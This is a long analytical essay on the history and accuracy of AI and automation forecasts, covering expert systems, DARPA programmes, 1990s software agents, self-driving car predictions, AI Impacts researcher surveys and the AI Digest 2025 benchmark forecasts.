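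The promoters of expert systems made bigger claims than this. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge held in machines would become a main source of national wealth and that Japan was about to capture it. Companies bought expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp, but the market for them collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less money. Many companies also found that their expert systems failed on cases slightly outside the rules and cost too much to keep up to date. The narrower claim that rules could save money on a well-defined job was correct.

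Most expert systems weren't agents, since they gave advice and a person acted on it. Two government programmes tried to go further.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could converse, reason and translate by running up to a billion logical inferences a second in parallel. They aimed for translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90% accuracy. By 1992, at a cost of around $400 million, the engineers had built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors and a language for programming them. They had not built a machine that could converse or translate to the planned standard, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Faster inference didn't help much because the hard part was giving the machines the right knowledge to reason from, and cheap general-purpose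 chips were soon nearly as fast as the special hardware.

The US responded with the Strategic Computing programme, on which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA chose military applications that would require advances in the technology. The Army's application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which was meant to find its own way along roads and then across open country. Martin Marietta built it as an eight-wheeled truck carrying computers. In 1985 it drove about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and by 1987 it was following a test road at around 20 km/h. Off the road, it drove a few hundred metres at about 3 km/h. Its vision software mistook shadows for the edge of the road, so a program that worked at noon could fail later the same day. DARPA ended the project in 1988.

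The Pilot's Associate was to be a set of cooperating expert systems that would track threats, monitor the aircraft and propose tactics to a fighter pilot. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each led a team, and their prototypes ran in simulators, but no fighter went into service with a Pilot's Associate. The work contributed to a similar project for helicopters in the 1990s.

DARPA's most celebrated success of the period was DART, a program that helped staff plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. Officials said it repaid the agency's whole investment in AI. People checked and used its plans, so it did not need computer vision or full autonomy.

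### The software agents of the 1990s

The internet seemed to be an easier environment for agents than the physical world, where they had to deal with obstacles such as shadows and mud. In the early 1990s, researchers such as Pattie Maes at MIT built programs that learned from a person's actions how to sort their email or schedule their meetings. If its confidence level was high enough, a program acted; otherwise it made a suggestion or did nothing.

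In 1994 the consultancy Ovum predicted that the US and European market for agent software would reach about $3.9 billion by 2000, up from under half a billion in 1995. The market analyst Peter Janca expected every significant application to include some form of agent by then.

General Magic, founded by former Apple engineers, created Telescript, a language that let a user send a small program across a network to a merchant's computer, where it would compare offers, buy a ticket and report back. AT&T opened a network for such programs in 1994 and closed it in 1996. Merchants and users each had little reason to join without the other, and the open web was growing fast and cost less. In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which compared music CD prices across online shops, and about a third of the shops blocked it.

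Whether the market forecast came true depends on what counts as an agent. By 2000, price comparison, spam filters and product recommendations were common, and all of them could count under a broad definition. None of them pursued a goal over many steps, as Telescript's programs were meant to. The obstacles were that programs couldn't read web pages written for people and that shops didn't want software that made customers care only about price.

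### Dated targets for self-driving cars

Self-driving vehicles have the fullest record of any agent technology, with decades of promises tied to specific dates and a product that now carries paying passengers. In 2000, the US Congress set a goal for a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. In 2015, the Army's ground robots were still mostly small, remote-controlled machines for jobs such as bomb disposal.

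DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and the best entrant covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. A forecast based on the first race would have been far too pessimistic, and the speed of the improvement helps explain why the next decade's forecasts were too optimistic.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
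| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Public trial rides with safety drivers in 2017; driverless rides open to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced car for ride services with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Not built; Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
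| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale driverless taxi service in cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | First small pilot in 2025 |
| Musk, 2025 | Tesla robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | A handful of cities by July 2026 |

Brin's forecast was on time if rides with a safety driver count, and three years late if they don't. The other forecasts missed their dates even when interpreted leniently.

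The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a longer list, of 20 predictions that major executives were making around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted 18 whose deadlines had passed and judged that none had come true, even late. He chose the list to illustrate hype, so it doesn't show how often the industry's predictions failed overall. He also doesn't accept a service as driverless if remote staff help its cars.

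Part of the difficulty is that driving well most of the time is far from enough. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a single death. A convincing demonstration drive takes an afternoon, so a company could be sincerely impressed by its prototype and still be many years from having enough evidence to justify removing the driver.

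Musk's forecasts also assumed that a single system would work everywhere. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) contrasts his earlier talk of a general solution with a July 2026 earnings call, when Tesla executives said that regulation differs from city to city. By then paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, but only 380,000 of those without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

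Tesla has since narrowed the gap. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised. In October, Lambert (2026) found in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo for one week, although Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. This also counts against Brooks, who wrote at the start of the year that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service.

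### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. He promised to grade them every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments beside it.

| Prediction for the US | No earlier than | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks did not accept the services of 2023, because people helped remotely |
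| Driverless delivery vehicles in restricted parts of a major city | 2023 | Not graded in the 2026 review |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this |
| Electric cars reach 30% of new car sales | 2027 | Below 10% for most of 2025 |

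Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He deserves credit for writing them down when many people thought him a pessimist. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. A prediction of "no earlier than 2500" would have passed every review so far while being uninformative. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars also gives a date by which the event should have happened. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence that Brooks knew when things would happen.

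The prediction for 2032 matters most for agents. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had described, eight years early. He didn't mark the prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars and the choice of stops is more limited than with a human driver. His scorecard has a separate category for cases like this, called "hemming and hawing".

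The strength of the objection depends on how often people step in. Brooks wrote that help was believed to come every few miles. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures that Waymo reports to California's utilities regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles and four times per 100 rides. The count may leave out brief questions that staff answer without the car stopping, but unless it leaves out nearly all of them, help now comes much less often than every few miles. On the ordinary meaning of Brooks's 2018 wording, the prediction was too pessimistic.

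Remote help can still matter a lot when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up, stopped cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. Brooks is right that such a service depends on people in a way that the 2017 forecasts did not mention.

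### A bet that came due in 2026

In November 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Timothy B. Lee, who had written about the technology, bet him $500 that they wouldn't. Under the terms Lee set out in *A Bet*, someone without a driving licence would have to be able to get into a car in Washington, DC, on the daughter's 16th birthday, give it an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep, and wake up there three to four hours later. The service had to be legal and generally available, and nobody could help guide the car from inside or remotely. A third person agreed to judge any dispute.

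Lee gave four reasons for doubt. The prototypes of 2010 relied on a human driver in tricky situations and probably couldn't cope with fog, rain or ice. Turning a prototype into a product usually takes longer than people expect. Carmakers would face large lawsuits even if their cars were safer than human drivers, and regulators would fear being blamed for any deaths caused by cars they had allowed. He added that serious legal debate would begin only once the cars had a good safety record, so the legal delays would come after the technical ones.

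Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that he had won the bet, which came due in March. Yet Lee had also doubted that consumers would have access to self-driving cars before the 2030s, and by early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week. If the two men had bet on whether the public could hail a driverless car in some American city, Avent would have won with more than five years to spare. He lost because the bet required a long motorway trip between two particular cities with no remote help. That was a fair test of whether his daughter needed a licence, but a poor test of whether driverless cars existed.

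Another bet is still open. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood, writing as codinghorror, staked $10,000 for charity against the game developer John Carmack. Carmack wins if cars at level 5 on the industry's automation scale are commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. A level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather, while a level 5 car does so in all conditions a person could handle. Carmack could therefore lose even if level 4 taxis were common in every large city. Brooks noted at the start of 2026 that nobody claimed to have reached level 5.

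### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo carried 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that it was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October, more than the ten Brooks had expected it to reach during the year. But Waymo had said in February that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026, and with two months left it had added about nine. Brooks's prediction for 50 cities would be wrong only if Waymo more than tripled its current number by the end of 2027.

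Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September, according to Hubbard. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only 8% higher than in April. Its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. That loss covers other businesses too, but it suggests that removing the driver has not yet made Waymo cheap to run.

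Regulators can also withdraw permission they have granted. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, six days after three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. It paused freeway rides in every market but still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets. A forecast that driverless taxis would be in wide use by 2026 has come true in the cities Waymo serves, unless it also said the taxis could go wherever a human driver goes.

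### What studies of old predictions found

Since anyone can pick cases to suit an argument, several researchers have tried to study old predictions as a set. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had commissioned two researchers to collect the predictions.

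Turning the predictions into dates took judgment. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he read extracts from the sources to interpret phrases such as "during this century", and used only dates that people had given or the midpoint of a range. A prediction made in 2000 for "this century" becomes 2100 if the phrase is read as a deadline, but 2050 if it is read as a range.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts disagreed widely, that their predictions resembled those of non-experts and past failed predictions, and that predictions most often fell 15 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the widely known comparison with non-experts was wrong because of a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts,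 but it doesn't show that they predict better. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so nobody could compare the two groups' accuracy directly.

The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison. It fits the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and Simon's 1965 forecast falls in the middle of the range. But a cluster in pooled data doesn't show that individuals keep pushing their dates back. If one person predicted 2010 in 1990, another predicted 2020 in 2000, and a third predicted 2030 in 2010, the pattern would be the same without anyone changing their mind. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the same people, or comparable samples, repeatedly.

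AI Impacts' reanalysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found that researchers working on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, and that a person's age had almost no relation to how far ahead they placed human-level AI (a correlation of −0.017). The six predictions from before 1980 were probably too early as a group compared with later ones, but six predictions are very little evidence for the common belief that early AI researchers as a whole were wildly optimistic.

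Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined a few well-known cases in depth, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of the field. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgment, and that predictions of every kind should carry more uncertainty. These lessons are sensible, but a handful of cases chosen for their fame can't establish how common the errors are.

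In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tested the view that AI has been repeatedly hyped and that people should therefore discount current forecasts. He thought the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that even the best-known predictions from those years make the period sound more extreme than it was. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow expert systems, not human-level machines. If that is right, the record contains one clear wave of premature forecasts of general AI rather than the repeated false alarms usually described. The review relies on Muehlhauser's own reading of the sources, and another historian could reasonably classify these periods differently.

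He later looked for lessons in long-range forecasts on other subjects and found little he could use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists four obstacles, which also apply to Simon's and Minsky's predictions: many forecasts are too vague to judge, the facts needed to check them can be hard to find, few give probabilities, and there is usually no simple baseline for comparison.

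Famous forecasts can greatly overstate the failure rate if writers quote failures more often than successes. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasts come true, and later writers quote 30% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. They will quote 12 failures and three successes, so readers will see a failure rate of 80% when the true rate is 40%. Case histories can show why the Autonomous Land Vehicle failed at dusk or why shops blocked BargainFinder, but even a large collection of them doesn't show how often forecasts fail.

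AI Impacts found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates for human-level AI than demographically similar people who answer surveys. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions at the time, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the survey as a single prediction in their dataset.

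## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, a large group of researchers, including many who would never make a public prediction, answers the same questions, whereas people who publish forecasts are self-selected and usually choose their own questions. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues ran the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked when AI would be able to do dozens of specific tasks, and when it would outperform people at everything. Many of the dates that respondents predicted for the specific tasks have now passed.

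### Who answered, and how answers became a date

For each survey, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published papers at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third.

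| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

Low response rates are normal for large surveys of experts, and they distort the results only if respondents think differently from non-respondents. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague about the topic and, in 2023, offered each respondent $50. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters because companies build most agents.

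Each respondent gave three numbers per question. A random half estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points, giving a smooth curve that rises from zero on the day of the survey towards 100%. They then averaged all the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

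The headline date, when the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, can differ from the typical respondent's date. Suppose three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 95%, 30% and 10%. The average is 45%, so the headline date probably falls soon after 2040, although two of the three think the event is unlikely by then.

The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try. A demonstration can therefore show that AI has reached a milestone, but a forecast can be right even if nobody has done the task.

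### The milestones closest to agent work

The table lists the tasks that most resemble agent work, along with three in mathematics. Each 2016 date is 2016 plus the median predicted wait. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give exact figures only for the tasks with the longest waits and plot the rest on a chart, so most dates in that column are upper limits. They plot the 2022 dates the same way. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 2022 dates were on average one year later.

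| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | by 2028 | Met in 2021; disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | by 2033 | Met in 2020; disputed |
| Play a random new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2028 | by 2033 | Open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | by 2033 | Missed the 2016 date |
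| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | by 2033 | Missed the 2016 date |
| Answer open-ended factual questions online better than an expert | 2026 | by 2028 | Met around 2025; disputed |
| Automate truck driving as an occupation | 2027 | about 2035 | Open |
| Build a website that takes payments | not asked | by 2028 | Met by 2025; disputed |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper | not asked | 2042 | Disputed |
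| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | by 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | not asked | 2050 | Met in 2026; disputed |

Most of the disputes come from strict wording. In the Python task, the system receives only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI's Codex could write such programs in 2021, but its training data included many sorting programs, so a strict grader could say it had more help than the question allowed.

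In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games, though the set does not include every Atari game. In the post *Atari early*, AI Impacts warned against reading much into one early success. It also noted that AI had not yet beaten the best players at Angry Birds, which it said survey respondents had expected within four years.

The survey item on web research covers "any" easily searchable question, so a strict grader would reject the claim over a single bad answer. Research tools released in 2025 could read dozens of pages and write a good answer, but not every time. Coding agents could build a payment site by 2025, although a site that works in a demonstration may still be insecure.

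The forecasts for physical tasks have held up less well. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding mixed laundry, but it was far slower than a shop employee. Robots have assembled small LEGO models, which is far short of being able to assemble any set sold in shops. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, but a truck driver's job also includes inspecting the vehicle, securing loads and coping with bad weather. The date forecast in the 2016 survey for automating the whole occupation is still a year away.

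The prediction about playing a randomly chosen, unfamiliar game as well as a human beginner is also unresolved. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, could follow instructions in some games it had not trained on, but that doesn't show it could meet this standard.

AI succeeded in mathematics far earlier than the respondents expected. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student scored 90. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one model, most of them written from a single prompt. But people had supplied the problems, and the milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems too. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 24 years before the date forecast for problems of that kind. The remaining dispute is over how much people contributed, because the survey question rules out human input after the initial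 instruction.

The forecast for machine-learning research is harder to judge. In 2025 a paper by Sakana AI's research system passed peer review at a conference workshop, but workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and people chose which of the system's papers to submit. A fair grader could leave the forecast unresolved, although its date of 2042 already looks late.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

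Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the predictions on narrow tasks as of February 2023. The respondents had expected about nine milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Multiplying all the predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. On this evidence, the respondents had no general tendency to predict milestones too early or too late.

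The score is less impressive than it sounds. If the scoring covered all 32 milestones, ten of which were reached, someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known the overall rate in 2016, so predicting it was an achievement. But the respondents were hardly better than a uniform guess at telling which milestones would come first.

The verdicts were also partly subjective. After publication, Levermore changed his verdicts on the video game StarCraft and on explaining a computer's moves in games, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* had argued that AI could already do the latter, citing a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it began making impossible ones. Levermore also left out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, although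 its abilities probably existed by the February cut-off.

The respondents had expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. AI reached most of the language tasks among them before their predicted dates. High-school history essays, for example, were predicted for 2026, but chatbots were writing good ones by 2023. AI missed the predicted dates for the laundry and LEGO milestones. The average error in 2023 hid these opposite errors, and correcting every date by the same factor would have made one group of predictions less accurate.

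The later surveys are harder to score. In the 2025 journal version of the third report, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 results and find that the predicted dates for 15 of them moved later. The survey design may partly explain this, because the team kept the old tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and a gamma curve cannot place an event in the past. Even a finished task therefore gets a date after the survey. The commenter on Levermore's post called the 2022 milestone answers "total garbage", which is too harsh for tasks like laundry that were clearly unfinished.

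### Different questions, different dates

In every survey, people asked for the probability of an event by a fixed date gave systematically later forecasts than people asked for a number of years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. For example, a 2023 respondent who thought an event had a 50% chance of happening by 2043 should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

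The wording of the question had a large effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, researchers asked for a number of years expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues weight the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, and this gives a combined forecast of 24 years.

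A second effect was even larger. Some respondents were asked about HLMI, and others about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts put the two events decades apart, although they should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is largely made up of tasks.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
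| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several causes. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard-to-automate jobs, such as surgeon, may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

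The occupation dates also depend heavily on the fitted curve. Respondents who gave probabilities were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. If someone gave full automation a 20% chance within that time, the year their probability reaches 50% comes entirely from the shape of the gamma curve. A date like 2116 is therefore weak evidence of what respondents expect in the twenty-second century.

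Small changes in wording can also mislead readers of survey results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ask experts and the public about AI. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, and the average estimate was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two differ because someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario may still be almost certain that most will choose another.

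### How far the HLMI date moved

The predicted date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2059, or to 2060 after later corrections to the analysis. AI Impacts described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The earlier date reflects a real change in researchers' views. Neither the larger sample nor the framing effect explains it, because researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as the others, and both surveys used the same mix of questions.

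Within a year, respondents' forecast for when machines will be better than humans at everything moved 13 years earlier, while their forecasts for specific tasks moved one year earlier on average. The larger shift suggests that the more distant forecast probably had little evidence behind it. Respondents can compare a task like writing a song with what current models do, but they have no similar way to estimate when machines will be better at everything.

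Other surveys had given similar dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds by 2040 to 2050, but under an easier definition, which required machines to do only most professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reported a 50% date of 2060 from a 2019 survey, again with different wording. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the groups overlapped and had the same public information.

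AI Impacts listed no newer round of the survey on its blog as of January 2026. Its latest posts on the series were a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of the survey's methods. The 2047 date is three years old and predates nearly all the agents that now do long software tasks, so it is not good evidence of what AI researchers think today.

### Why the distant dates can't be scored yet

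The only HLMI date that has passed is the 2016 survey's 10% date, 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, but the forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance, so it is little evidence of the forecast's accuracy. The same will be true if HLMI has not arrived by the next date, 2027. HLMI arriving in 2030 would not refute a forecast of 50% by 2047, although it would favour people who had given earlier dates.

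The 2023 survey asked each person about too few events to identify which respondents forecast well, and adding respondents would not change that. All 1,714 people who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were forecasting the same event, so their answers will eventually be checked against one outcome. The milestone questions cover more events, but each person answered only four of them.

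The errors on near milestones also don't show which way to adjust the HLMI date. The 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about language and mathematics and too optimistic about robots. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task to be automated. If that is physical work, a forecaster who badly underestimated AI in mathematics could still predict HLMI too early.

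## Forecasting contests with dated questions

People who gave AI Impacts a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Forecasting contests can be checked sooner because they ask about the next few years. They put the same questions to many people and fix the resolution criteria in advance. The most useful recent example is AI Digest's 2025 survey. About half of the survey covered benchmarks for skills that agents need, such as coding and using a computer.

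### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. This produced a group with unusual views who were clearly not typical AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most (73%) had worked on or studied AI, but four-fifths of those had done so for five years or less. The HLMI question covered only cognitive tasks, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the 2047 date from AI Impacts' survey.

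| Question for the end of 2025 | Baseline given | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: 500 real issues from Python software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
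| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI rates a model's autonomy risk as medium or higher | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

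On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so the respondents correctly expected AI to do slightly better than the expert. The pace multiplier (the actual gain divided by the predicted gain) ranges from 0.78 for SWE-Bench Verified to 1.74 for Cybench. The median across the five benchmarks is 1.06, much closer to 1 than the 0.65 that Lifland and Kokotajlo first calculated for *AI 2027*.

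Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath median was so accurate. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December, while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. About a third of the ranked forecasters had answered before the announcement, and o3's score exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. When Epoch AI pooled the forecasts, the two groups' errors nearly cancelled out.

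Two of the other benchmark results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may have done better. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the respondents' error from 6 points to 13. OSWorld's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score isn't strictly comparable with the baseline.

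### Why the respondents missed

The respondents badly underestimated both Cybench scores and revenue, and the organisers had given them an outdated baseline for each. The survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. A respondent who expected a 27-point gain would have predicted 72% from the correct baseline instead of 62%, halving the error.

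Some of the rest came from how people reasoned. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that many had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would withhold high scores on a hacking benchmark to avoid scrutiny.

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times twelve. The baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the old baseline and the underestimate of growth each contributed a factor of about 1.4.

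Epoch AI attributes more of the error to respondents underestimating growth. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, but this was clear in only two of the 33 written explanations.

On SWE-Bench Verified, the respondents were too optimistic. Some argued that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark, and others that scores usually rise quickly to saturation once they pass the middle of the range. OpenAI had also reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues rejected that score because it counted the best of five attempts at each problem, and the contest allowed only one. Epoch AI found no clear reason why progress stopped at 80.9%. Together, the many models it had tested solved 87%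 of the problems, so a forecast of 88% was too high for the best single model but close to the share of problems that at least one model could solve.

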